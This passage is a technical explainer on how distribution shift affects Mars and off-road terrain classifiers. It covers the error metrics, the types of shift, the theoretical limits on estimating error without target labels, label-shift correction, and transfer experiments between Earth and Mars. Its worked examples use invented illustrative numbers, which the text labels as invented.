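# Distribution shift and human verification of terrain classifiers in new environments

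## How a terrain classifier works and what changes in a new place

A terrain classifier is a computer model that takes a camera image and assigns a type of ground, such as sand or bedrock, to the whole image or to each of its pixels. Engineers build these models for planetary rovers and for off-road vehicles on Earth, to help the vehicle or its operators choose where to drive. To train a model, people label a set of images, and a program adjusts the model until its output agrees with their labels. The place where those images were taken is called the source environment, and the place where the vehicle will drive is called the target environment. A model may be trained on images from a test yard on Earth and used on Mars, or trained on images from one rover's cameras and used on another's.

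Distribution shift means any difference between source and target in the images, the labels or the relation between them. A classifier's test score describes its behaviour on data like the test data, and a shift can make that score worthless without any outward sign. One safeguard is human verification, in which specialists label some images from the new place and compare their labels with the model's. But specialists have limited time, and they can't label ground that no camera has photographed yet. The practical problem is deciding when this check must happen before anyone trusts the classifier.

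### From an image to a path

Curiosity, the NASA rover that landed on Mars in 2012, carries a pair of greyscale navigation cameras on its mast. An image from one of these cameras is a grid of 1024 by 1024 brightness values. *AI4MARS* (Swan, Atha and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of about 35,000 images from three Mars rovers. Volunteers labelled most of them, and rover drivers and scientists labelled a small test set. The labels were soil, bedrock, sand and big rock. Only big rock is defined by size, as more than 30 cm high and at least 50 cm wide, because rocks taller than about 30 cm are risky for a rover to drive over. The other three labels depend on how the ground looks to the person labelling it.

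To classify an image, the team shrank it to 513 by 513 pixels and passed it through a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training. For each pixel such a network computes one score per ground type. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(type k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the classifier scores a pixel 0.70 for soil, 0.22 for sand, 0.07 for bedrock and 0.01 for big rock. The software labels the pixel soil because that score is the highest, and treats 0.70 as its confidence in that label.

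Once the classifier has labeled the terrain, the rover's software has to turn the labels into a route. *Towards Safer Planetary Exploration* (Chiuchiarelli, Franchini and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to do this with the same four labels. Each label has a value between 0 and 1, where a higher value means a lower cost of driving there: 0.8 for soil, 0.7 for bedrock, 0.5 for sand and 0.0 for big rock. The team set these values by hand, based on the rover's design and the failures of past missions. The software multiplies the value by the classifier's confidence, so soil at confidence 0.60 gets 0.48, slightly worse than sand at full confidence. It then uses depth data to place each pixel on a grid of the ground around the rover. It combines each cell's appearance and slope costs in a weighted sum, and a path planner searches the resulting cost map for the lowest-cost route.

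Multiplying by confidence gives some protection against low-confidence errors but almost none against high-confidence ones. For example, a big rock that the network labels soil at confidence 0.95 receives 0.76 when it should receive 0. Chiuchiarelli and colleagues trained on synthetic images and tested only in simulation, so their work illustrates the design but does not establish how well it performs on real ground.

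Another design puts a physical quantity between the label and the cost. Slip is the shortfall between the motion that the wheels should have produced and the motion that took place. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, compute it as

S = ‖p_wheel − p_visual‖ / d_wheel

where p_wheel is the position according to wheel rotation, p_visual is the position according to successive camera images, and d_wheel is the distance according to the wheels. If the wheels turn far enough for 1 m and the images show 0.4 m of progress, slip is 0.6. Helmick, Angelova and Matthies, in *Terrain Adaptive Navigation for Planetary Rovers*, fitted a separate curve of slip against slope for each ground type. Their classifier's label selects the curve, the curve predicts the slip, and the slip raises the cost of the cell. A wrong label therefore means a prediction from the wrong curve.

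The output does not always go to a planner on the vehicle. *SPOC*, a web page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes a family of Mars terrain classifiers. It lists some versions for operations on Earth, where human drivers can overrule a bad map, and others for use on board. One on-board version, SPOC-Lite, outputs only the probability of sand.

### Why measuring the shape is not enough

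Perseverance, NASA's newest Mars rover, does most of its driving based on the shape of the ground, which it measures with stereo cameras. Chiu and colleagues describe how its navigation software turns each stereo pair into a height map, fits a small plane to each patch, and computes a driving penalty from quantities such as tilt and roughness. Level loose sand and level firm soil can have the same tilt and nearly the same roughness, but they differ in traversability, meaning whether a given vehicle can drive over them and with how much difficulty or risk.

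Helmick and colleagues separate geometric hazards, which a range sensor can identify from shape alone, from non-geometric hazards, which stop a rover through physical properties such as density or cohesion. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance's standard autonomous mode avoids geometric hazards and the keep-out zones that people draw in advance. Much of the judgement about ground type therefore still comes from people on Earth.

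Helmick and colleagues tested the value of that judgement in one experiment at JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor area of 55 by 45 m with sand, soil, rocks and artificial bedrock. They gave two planners the same panorama and goal, between nine and ten metres away. The planner that used only shape chose the gentler ground on the left and turned uphill near the end. The planner with a terrain classifier chose a steeper route over bedrock, where the learned curves predicted very little slip even at 20 to 25 degrees. The rover slipped a total of 1.78 m on the bedrock route and reached the goal, but on the shape-only route it slipped 4.78 m (the plot of the run gives 4.38 m) and stalled before getting there. Each planner was run only once, and the training images came from the same yard. The experiment shows that accounting for ground type can change a route and why that can matter, but not how often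 it matters or whether the classifier would have worked elsewhere.

### Training, fine-tuning and the scores

During training, a program compares the network's output with the human label at each pixel, computes a penalty for the disagreement, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats. Swan and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, rather than with random weights, and continued training it on Mars images. Continuing training on a new and usually smaller set of images is called fine-tuning. It ordinarily needs labels from the new place, which are scarce.

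Five measures recur in the literature. For one ground type, such as big rock, let TP be the big-rock pixels the classifier labels correctly, FN the big-rock pixels it labels as something else, and FP the pixels of other ground it labels as big rock.

- Pixel accuracy is the share of all labelled pixels, of every type, that receive the correct label.
- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of real big rock that the classifier finds.
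- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of its big-rock labels that are correct.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of the two is low.
- Overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union), is TP / (TP + FP + FN). Authors often report its average over all types.

The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 pixels, 3% of which are big rock. Big rock makes up roughly the same share of the AI4Mars data, according to Zooniverse, the volunteer website that hosted the labelling. Rows show the true terrain type and columns show the classifier's label.

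| True type | Soil | Bedrock | Sand | Big rock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | 4,400 | 40 | 55 | 5 | 4,500 |
| Bedrock | 60 | 2,900 | 30 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Sand | 40 | 20 | 2,135 | 5 | 2,200 |
| Big rock | 120 | 50 | 10 | 120 | 300 |

Pixel accuracy is 9,555 out of 10,000, or 95.6%. Recall for big rock is 120 out of 300, or 40%, so the classifier misses most of the obstacle pixels. It labels 120 of the missed pixels as soil, the easiest ground to drive on. Precision is 120 out of 140, or 86%, F1 is 55% and IoU is 37.5%. The IoU averaged over the four types still looks respectable at 79%. Deleting the big-rock label from the classifier would lower accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points.

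Real results show the same pattern in milder form. One of Swan and colleagues' models reached 94.97% overall accuracy but labelled 11.67% of big-rock pixels as soil. One of the methods that Chiu and colleagues compared on Perseverance data had a precision of 0.751 and a recall of 0.080 for hazardous ground, so most of its warnings were right, but it missed 92% of the hazardous ground.

The kind of error matters as well as the number, but accuracy counts all errors equally. In slides, the Canadian company Mission Control Space Services (2018) reported 85% accuracy for a classifier on 6,106 samples of consolidated (firm) and unconsolidated (loose) ground. The classifier mislabeled 680 firm samples as loose, which might cause a rover to take some detours, and 259 loose samples as firm, which could cause a rover to get trapped.

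### Four kinds of shift

Each place has a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives how often each image x occurs there with each correct label y. It factors as either p(x) p(y|x) or p(y) p(x|y). The kind of shift depends on which factor changes.

Covariate shift changes p(x), the mix of images, but not p(y|x), the probability of each terrain label given an image. Bedrock under a film of reddish dust in low sunlight may be rare in images from an Earth test yard and common on Mars, but a geologist would call it bedrock in both places. Training included few such images, so it did little to constrain the network's output on them.

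In label shift, p(y), the share of each ground type, changes, but each type looks the same as before. Suppose the invented table describes a yard on Earth, and the rover then drives in a Martian boulder field where big rock covers 20% of the pixels and the other types keep their relative proportions. Recall for each type stays the same because neither the classifier nor the look of the terrain has changed. Pixel accuracy falls from 95.6% to about 86% because the type the classifier handles worst has become common, while precision for big rock rises to about 98%.

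Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that ground that looks the same now needs a different label or behaves differently under a wheel. A rover that can climb a sand slope on Earth may fail on one that looks the same in photographs on Mars, where gravity is weaker. The shift can also occur between two places on Mars. Maimone and colleagues describe a slope that looked much like ground Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before but was far less cohesive than the team expected. A "safe to cross" label becomes wrong after such a shift. If the label is only "sand", it is still correct, and the error is in the slip curve or the penalty that engineers assigned to sand.

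Finally, the new place may contain a novel class, a ground type for which the classifier has no label. *DeepTerramechanics* (2018) describes terrain classification as identifying the ground from among a list of candidates, so the classifier has to choose from that list even when nothing on it fits. *Slip prediction using visual information* (2007) reports tests on soil, sand, gravel and woodchips, which are sensible classes for its Earth sites, but a classifier with only those four labels would have to give one of them to Martian bedrock. It can also do so with high confidence, because softmax scores add up to one whether or not the right answer is on the list.

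### What is physically different on Mars

Moving from Earth to Mars introduces several of these shifts at once. Some of the physical causes change how the terrain looks in images, some change how the ground affects a wheel, and a few do both.

| Cause | Effect on the image | Effect on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Light and airborne dust | Colour, contrast, shadows | None |
| Dust on the ground | Masks colour and texture | Small if thin, but it can hide softer ground |
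| Camera and colour | Greyscale or colour, resolution, lens | None |
| Viewing height | Angle, apparent scale, hidden ground behind rocks | None |
| No vegetation | No grass, leaves or trees as cues | No roots to bind the soil |
| Weaker gravity | Little or none | Less weight on the wheel, looser grains |
| Soil mechanics | Often none | Grip and sinkage |

Engineers have worked longest on the causes that affect only the image. Helmick and colleagues normalised colours to reduce the effect of lighting and found classification "still quite effective" across a wide range of light, but listed lighting as unfinished work. Chiuchiarelli and colleagues name strong reflections, lens flare and shadow as problems for classifying by appearance. Cameras can differ even on the same rover. Curiosity's navigation cameras are greyscale, while its Mastcam records colour. Swan and colleagues left out images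 from the fish-eye cameras on the rovers' bodies because the mast cameras sit higher and have finer angular resolution, so training a network on their dataset does not train it on views from the lower cameras.

Gravity on Mars is about three-eighths of Earth's, as *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026) notes. Testing a lighter rover on Earth, or hanging part of its weight from a cable, reduces the load on the wheels but leaves the sand under full Earth gravity. The simulations in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Robotic space rovers keep getting stuck. UW engineers have figured out why* indicate that Earth's gravity makes sand firmer than it would be on the Moon or Mars, so a light test rover performs better than the real one would there. *Using physics-based simulation towards eliminating empiricism in extraterrestrial terramechanics applications* (2024) reaches the same conclusion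 for a lunar rover of roughly 500 kg, and proposes testing the full-weight rover on Earth and extrapolating with scaling laws for granular material. These results come mainly from simulation, though the Wisconsin group checked its model against measurements at a NASA soil laboratory. If they hold, slip curves learned on Earth will tend to underestimate slip on Mars, and improving the classifier's images or labels won't reveal the error.

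A camera records soil properties such as grain size, cohesion and compaction only where they affect the surface. Some systems therefore add measurements from the wheels. *SlipNet* (2024), for example, trains on wheel-encoder data as well as images and revises its terrain classes during the drive. The wheel data comes only from ground the vehicle has already reached, so it helps more with the next few metres than with the first.

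### The question in exact form

A classifier has scored well on labelled images from the source environment. What evidence justifies relying on it in the target environment?

Relying on the classifier in a new place has to mean something definite, for instance that recall for big rock stays above 95%, or that a rover following the cost map seldom exceeds a given slip. These two claims need different evidence. Specialists can test the first by labelling images from the new place, because recall depends on how the classifier labels images. Slip also depends on how the wheels behave on terrain with a given label. Even perfect agreement with the specialists wouldn't test that, because they judge from the same photographs. Testing it requires driving or some physical measurement of the ground.

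A good score on the source data supports either claim only if we also assume that certain kinds of shift are absent. Until someone labels or drives over terrain in the new place, the only data from it are unlabelled images, which can show that p(x) has changed but not whether p(y|x) has changed too.

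## What theory says can be known without labels from the new place

Even with plenty of labelled images from the source environment and unlimited unlabelled images from the target environment, a rover team can't determine how many errors its classifier makes in the target environment without further assumptions. Learning theorists have proved this in several ways, and they have also found assumptions under which the same data are enough. In practice, the team can sometimes use unlabelled images to refute these assumptions, but can't use them to confirm that the assumptions hold.

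### The error bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's target error. Their result covers classifiers with two labels, so let the labels be soil and sand. It holds for every classifier h in a chosen family, such as all the classifiers that one network can become as its weights vary:

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½D + λ

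Source error is the share of source pixels that h labels wrongly. The team can measure it with the labels it already has.

D, the divergence, measures how much the source and target images differ, as far as classifiers in the family can detect. Any two classifiers from the family disagree on some fraction of source pixels and some fraction of target pixels. D is twice the largest gap between those two fractions that any pair can produce. Counting disagreements takes no labels, so the team can estimate D from unlabelled images. In a simpler version, a program trains a classifier to tell source images from target images. The divergence is 0 if that classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it never makes a mistake.

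λ is the error of the best joint classifier. For each classifier in the family, add its source error to its target error. The smallest sum is λ, and a large λ means that no single classifier in the family does well in both places. Half of this sum is a target error, so nobody can measure λ without target labels.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier, the one whose source and target errors have the smallest sum, λ. Wherever h is wrong in the target environment, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source pixels by at most ½D. On source pixels they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up, the target error of h is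 at most its source error plus ½D plus λ.

With a source error of 4%, a ½D of 0.10 and a λ of 0.03, the target error is at most 17%. If λ is 0.40 instead, the limit rises to 54%, but the team would still see the same source error and ½D.

The bound also has weaknesses that matter for rovers. A network could probably learn to tell an Earth test yard from Mars with hardly a mistake. ½D would then be close to 1, and the bound would permit any target error at all, even for a classifier that works perfectly on Mars. In addition, a team with a finite number of images must add a sampling term,

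4 √((2v log(2n) + log(2/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of unlabelled samples from each place, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. For a modest v of 1,000, with 35,000 samples from each place and δ at 5%, the term is about 3.2, although an error rate can never exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 60 million independent samples from each place, and neighbouring pixels of one image are not independent. For a modern network, then, the bound is useful for showing which quantities matter, and much less useful for producing a number.

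### Two worlds with the same images

A small example shows what goes wrong without target labels. Suppose 30% of the pixels in the target images are smooth dark patches, and the classifier calls all of them soil. It labels 95% of the remaining pixels correctly. Those remaining pixels include some sand, which covers 10% of all pixels, and the classifier finds 95% of it. The dark patches are all firm soil in world A and all soft sand in world B, but the images are identical in both worlds.

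| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| What the dark patches are | Firm soil | Soft sand |
| Correct pixels in dark patches | 30% of the image | 0% |
| Correct pixels elsewhere | 66.5% of the image | 66.5% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 66.5% |
| Recall for sand | 95% | 24% |

Any method for estimating accuracy without target labels receives the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both, but the true accuracies differ by 30 points. An estimate of 81.5%, the midpoint, is wrong by 15 points in each world, and any other estimate is wrong by more in one of them. A method that picks its answer at random still has an average error of at least 15 points in one world. For sand recall, which matters more for a rover that could get stuck, the unavoidable error is about 36 points. More images would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

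The example also illustrates λ. Suppose the source images look the same as the target images, including the 30% of dark patches, and that the patches in the source environment are firm soil. D is then zero in both worlds. In world A, a single classifier can be right about the patches in both environments. In world B, a classifier that calls a patch soil is wrong in the target environment, and one that calls it sand is wrong in the source environment, so λ is at least 0.30.

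Who could supply the missing label depends on what the label means. If it records what specialists would call the ground, a specialist can label a dark patch by looking at it, even though no algorithm could have worked out the answer from the source data. If it records how the ground behaves under a wheel, even a specialist cannot determine the label from photographs alone.

### The published impossibility results

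Theorists have used pairs of worlds like these to prove limits on several tasks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked whether a better training algorithm could do without the assumptions behind the error bound. They considered a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, where an image of a given appearance keeps its label. The first two are enough together, but covariate shift can't replace either of them. If a team assumes only covariate shift and one of the other two, then for every algorithm and every number of training images, there is some target labelling on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error of 50% or more. The proof requires far more possible inputs than the family of classifiers can handle flexibly, a condition that camera images easily meet.

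Covariate shift, the assumption that labels haven't changed between environments, helps very little by itself, as one of the paper's examples shows. Imagine ground patches as evenly spaced points on a line. The source environment contains only the odd-numbered points, all of them soil, and the target environment only the even-numbered points, all of them sand. The two sets interleave so finely that a classifier with a single cutoff can hardly tell them apart, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both places and so none changes its label. Yet a classifier trained on the source gets almost every target point wrong. Camera images resemble this case, because exactly the same grid of brightness values hardly ever occurs twice. The assumption is therefore useful only if similar images also tend to have similar labels.

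*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating an existing classifier's accuracy in a new environment without labels from it is, in general, no easier than training a good classifier for that environment. The proof considers a method that must work for any classifier and is given complete information about the source environment, including labels, and about the target images. Such a method can recover the accuracy only if the data and the assumptions together determine p(y|x), the probability of each label given an image, in the target environment. Anyone who knew p(y|x) could build the best possible classifier directly. The proof doesn't rule out methods that rely on some special property of one classifier.

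Garg and colleagues add that an assumption that works for one kind of shift gives wrong answers for another. Their example uses bell curves, but a simpler one shows the same problem. Suppose a classifier calls smooth patches sand and rough patches soil. In the source environment, 80% of the ground is soil and 20% is sand, and 20% of the soil patches and 90% of the sand patches are smooth. That makes 34% of all patches smooth, and the classifier's error is 18%. In the target environment, 55% of the patches are smooth. Under label shift, where the shares of the ground types change but each type looks the same as before, sand must now cover half the ground, and the error falls to 15%. Under covariate shift, where the share of smooth patches changes but a patch of a given texture is as likely to be soil as before, 47% of the smooth patches are still soil, and the error rises to 27%. The unlabeled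 target images fit both assumptions equally well, so they don't show whether the classifier has become better or worse.

A classifier could try to avoid the problem by always answering "soil or sand", which is right in both world A and world B, but a path planner can't use that answer. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that return sets of labels, as conformal prediction does, in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They proved that any label-free rule that is reliable enough for every class in both worlds must return larger sets than necessary in one of them. In the example, it would have to mark most of the dark patches "soil or sand" even in world A, where "soil" would be enough. The result applies when p(y|x) may change in any way. Han and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label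 shift or a limit on the size of the change.

Detecting novel classes, the ground types for which the classifier has no label, also has limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that train only on known classes but must classify known ground and flag anything new. It calls the task learnable if one algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every case under consideration. No algorithm meets this standard when the cases include every possible combination of known and novel ground, because some novel ground then looks the same as known ground. Flagging such a patch is better than accepting it only if novel ground is common enough, and the training images contain no information about how common it is.

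The task can remain unlearnable even when novel ground never looks like known ground. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, provided that for every image some classifier in the family can flag it as novel, and that classifiers in the family can accept infinitely many images as known. Intuitively, the border between known and novel ground could run anywhere, and a family of limited flexibility can't draw every possible border.

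A similar limit applies to digital images, even though only finitely many of them exist. A companion theorem, about ranking images from familiar to unfamiliar, requires only that the number of possible inputs exceed (28v + 14) log(14v + 7), where v is again a VC dimension. If v is one billion, this threshold is less than 10¹². An eight-pixel patch with 256 grey levels already has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

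Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. In one such case, there are a limited number of possible known environments, and each has a single detector that does nearly as well as possible on the known ground and on every kind of novel ground at once. They conclude that one detector should not be expected to work everywhere, and that detection is most promising when novel images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. Discarded hardware on the Martian surface fits that description better than unfamiliar sand does.

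Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier results too pessimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for all cases, from the weaker standard of non-uniform learnability, where the amount may vary with the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker standard, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. This standard is less help to a team that must decide before a drive, because the amount of data required depends on facts about the new place that the team doesn't yet know.

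### When images keep their labels

Under covariate shift, the classifier is wrong about images of a given appearance equally often in both places, and only the mix of images differs. Importance weighting corrects for the new mix by giving each labelled source pixel x the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

and averaging the errors with those weights. The result is an estimate of target error that uses no target labels.

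Suppose dusty bedrock makes up 5% of the source pixels, and the classifier mislabels 30% of it and 3% of everything else. Its source error is about 4.4%. If dusty bedrock makes up 40% of the target pixels, each dusty source pixel gets a weight of 8 and every other source pixel gets a weight of about 0.63. The weighted error is 13.8%, which is the correct target error if covariate shift holds.

The method becomes unreliable when the source environment has few images like those in the target environment. If only one of 10,000 labelled source pixels is dusty, its weight is 4,000. The estimated target error is then 41.8% if the classifier got that pixel wrong and 1.8% if it got it right. If no source pixels are dusty, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero, and there is no measured error on dusty pixels to multiply by it. Garg and colleagues therefore include a support condition in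 their statement of covariate shift, which requires every kind of image in the target environment to also occur in the source environment. A move from Earth to Mars is likely to violate this condition for some of the ground, and this will tend to be the unfamiliar ground that worries the team most.

Engineers can also use the weights to retrain a classifier so that it concentrates on source images that resemble the target. Ben-David and colleagues show the risk with a pair of cases in their impossibility paper. Each patch has a smoothness from 0 to 1, and the source patches are spread evenly over that range. Patches between 0.7 and 0.9 are sand, and all others are soil. The classifier can use only one cutoff, labeling patches below it soil and patches above it sand. The best cutoff for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the smoothest 10% of patches. The target environment consists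 entirely of those patches.

If they are soil in the target environment too, the original classifier gets all of them wrong, and retraining with weights moves the cutoff to 1 and gets all of them right. If they are sand there, the results are reversed. Sand on Mars that looks like the soil of a test yard would be an example. The sand case violates the covariate shift assumption, but the team has the same data in both cases, so it could not tell that the correction had done harm.

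### When only the shares of the ground types change

Label shift is easier to handle, because the team needs to estimate only the share of each ground type. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, argue that the label shift assumption suits tasks where the label causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms or an object causes an image. The assumption is somewhat plausible for terrain, because the type of ground causes much of what a camera records. But light and dust also affect the image, and label shift requires their effects on each type to be the same in both places.

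The method rests on a simple fact. If each type looks the same as before, the classifier confuses the types at the same rates as before. With only soil and sand, let a be the share of true sand that the classifier calls sand, and b the share of true soil that it calls sand. The team measures both on labelled source images. If sand covers a share s of the new place, the classifier will call a share

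r = a·s + b·(1 − s)

of the pixels sand. The team can count r without any labels and solve for s:

s = (r − b) / (a − b)

With more types, a and b become a table of confusion rates, called the confusion matrix, and the solution requires inverting it. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true shares as the data grow if each type looks the same in both places, every type in the target environment occurs in the source data, and the matrix is invertible. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. The proof does not cover a target environment that contains a new type.

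Two rates published for AI4Mars, a collection of labelled Mars images, show how much the shares of soil and sand would matter if those were the only terrain types. The classifier predicted sand for 93.45% of sand pixels and 0.57% of soil pixels.

| True share of sand | Share called sand | Precision for sand | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.1% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 90% | 0.9% |
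| 1% | 1.5% | 62% | 0.6% |

Where sand covers 1% of the ground, more than a third of the pixels that the classifier marks as sand are soil. The classifier hasn't changed and still finds 93.45% of the sand, but soil is now 99 times as common as sand, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Overall accuracy rises even though precision drops, so measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. If the classifier marks 1.4988% of the pixels as sand, the equation gives (0.014988 − 0.0057) / 0.9288 = 0.01, the correct share of sand. The team can then calculate the new precision from that share without labelling anything in the new place.

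These figures depend on the confusion rates staying the same. Suppose the sand share is 1% but the false-alarm rate has risen from 0.57% to 1.2%, perhaps because low sunlight makes soil look smoother. The classifier now labels 2.1% of the pixels as sand. The equation still uses the old rates, so it gives a sand share of 1.7% and a precision of 74%. The true precision is 44%, so the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth, from 62% to 74%.

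The team can use the count r as a partial check on the label shift assumption, under which r must lie between b and a, here between 0.57% and 93.45%. If the classifier calls 0.2% of a large number of pixels sand, the equation gives a negative share, so the team knows that the assumption is false. A value inside the range does not prove that the assumption is true, as the low-sunlight example shows.

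There are reasons to doubt that the rates from this test set would hold on a drive. Swan and colleagues, who built AI4Mars, chose the expert test images for Curiosity in roughly equal numbers from seven types of terrain mapped from orbit. Of the 323 images, 85 came from sand dunes or from sandy pits and ripple fields, so the share of sand in the test set reflects the sampling plan and need not match any particular route. The equation can correct for a mismatch in the share of sand, but not for the instruction that experts label only the ground they were confident about. A drive also crosses ground that experts would hesitate to label, and the classifier's confusion rates may well be worse there.

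The equation becomes unreliable when the classifier heavily confuses two types, because it divides any error in r by a − b. This multiplies the error by only 1.08 at the AI4Mars rates, but by 20 when a is 30% and b is 25%. If a equals b, the equation has no solution. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) describes the extreme case for any method, in which images carry no information about labels, so the shares can change without altering the target images. The paper also finds that ambiguity can arise even when the images are informative, and it distinguishes whether the target images single out one shift from whether a team has enough data to estimate it.

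*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) relaxes the label shift assumption by letting class shares change differently in different groups. If the true- and false-positive rates within each group stay the same, and each example's group is known, the overall target error can be worked out without target labels. The paper doesn't deal with terrain, but a rover team might use terrain types mapped from orbit as the groups.

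*Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes estimating the ratio of new to old label frequencies as the hardest step, and notes that the method of Lipton and colleagues works only for discrete labels. Terrain labels such as soil and sand are discrete, but slip is continuous, so a model that predicts slip directly from images would need a different method.

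### Whether real shifts resemble the worst case

Engineers may reply that these proofs depend on an adversary who chooses labels to defeat the estimate, as in the two-worlds example, and that no one arranged the soils of Mars to defeat a classifier. The theorists partly agree. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect the difference between source and target labellings to be small in practice, and Han and colleagues present their theorem as a worst case.

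Experiments partly support the reply. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates accuracy from the share of target images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. On most of their image collections, which included artificially corrupted photographs and newly gathered ones, the best version was off by an average of 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points. It did worse when the target images showed varieties of the known classes that were missing from training, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points across four collections. A terrain classifier faces this problem when Mars has a kind of sand that the test yard lacks.

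The method works when the confidence threshold that gives the right error rate in the source environment also does so in the target environment. Unlabelled images can't test this assumption, because it concerns how labels relate to images in the new place. The classifier's confidence in each dark patch is the same in worlds A and B, so the method returns the same estimate for both. Trusting the method because it succeeded elsewhere means assuming that the new place is more like the benchmark collections where it did well than those where it did badly.

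If world B has probability p, the expected accuracy is 96.5% minus 30p points. That is 96.2% when p is one in a hundred and 86.5% when it is one in three. The images are the same in both worlds, so we can't estimate p from them. A geologist might be able to estimate it from how the ground formed or what rovers have found nearby. But even if p is small, a rover in world B will drive onto soft sand that its map shows as soil.

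Such pairs can occur in nature without an adversary. The slope described earlier, which was far less cohesive than it looked, is a real example, although it doesn't show how common they are.

Another response is to assume less about the new place and collect a few labels there. Vilalta, Dhar Gupta and colleagues (2018) did this in *A General Approach to Domain Adaptation with Applications in Astronomy*, which included classifying Martian landforms from elevation maps. They allowed both the inputs and the relation between inputs and labels to change, and assumed only that the best models for source and target have similar complexity, such as a similar number of units in a neural network. This assumption helps determine how flexible the new model should be, but not which landform is which. An expert therefore labels a random starting set, then repeatedly labels the example closest to the model's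 decision boundary until reaching a fixed limit. In the two-worlds example, where the dark patches are either all soil or all sand, one reliable label on one patch would be enough to tell which.

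## Transfer experiments between Earth, Mars and different rovers

The proofs do not establish how much accuracy a terrain classifier loses when it moves to a new place. Researchers have measured this loss in transfer experiments, a term that covers three different set-ups. A good score in one set-up is weak evidence about performance in the other two.

In fine-tuned transfer, a network trains on a large collection of Earth images and then continues training on labelled images from Mars. In label-free transfer, the model trains without Mars labels, which researchers use only to score it afterwards. In cross-rover transfer, a model trained on one rover's images classifies images from another rover on the same planet.

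A team whose rover has just landed has no labels from the site, so its situation resembles label-free or cross-rover transfer. A reported accuracy of 95% for transfer from Earth to Mars may come from fine-tuned transfer, which requires labels the team doesn't have yet.

### Earth images first, then Mars labels

In 2018, researchers did not yet know whether a network trained on photographs from Earth could learn to classify images from another planet. Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Deep Mars* by fine-tuning AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer with one for 24 new categories and continued training on labelled colour images from Curiosity. They wanted to build an image search for NASA's public archive, so most of the categories are parts of the rover, such as wheel, drill and scoop. "Ground" is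 a single category, so the network did not have to distinguish sand from bedrock.

Wagstaff and colleagues split the images by Martian day, so that the network was trained on images from early in the mission and tested on later ones. This makes the experiment relevant to terrain classification, because a classifier trained early in a mission would be used on whatever the rover photographed next. A random split would have put pictures from the same day into both the training and test sets. The team used the middle period for validation, which checks the network on images kept out of training.

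| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martian days | 3–181 | 182–564 | 565–1060 |
| Images | 3,746 | 1,640 | 1,305 |
| Share from the close-up camera | 9% | 83% | 56% |
| Share labelled "ground" | 62.5% | 5.3% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy, one network for all cameras | 98.7% | 72.8% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, one network per camera | 98.7% | 83.7% | 50.2% |

Part of the fall from 98.7% to 66.7% comes from testing on new images rather than from the passage of time, since a network usually does better on the images it trained on even when nothing has shifted. Without a random split for comparison, we can't tell how large that part is. But the table also shows two large shifts. The close-up camera supplied few of the training images and most of the later ones, and "ground" was the subject of most training images but only one in nineteen later ones. The rover and its cameras stayed the same,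 but the rover went to new places and its operators chose different things to photograph.

The last row shows that validation with correct labels can favour the wrong design if the images come from an earlier part of the mission. Giving each camera its own network raised accuracy by 11 points on the validation images, so a team relying on that result would have chosen this design. On images from the following period, it lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

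Confidence also became less reliable. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, 94.3% were right in the validation period but only 84.0% in the test period, even though this threshold left 52% of the test-period images unlabelled.

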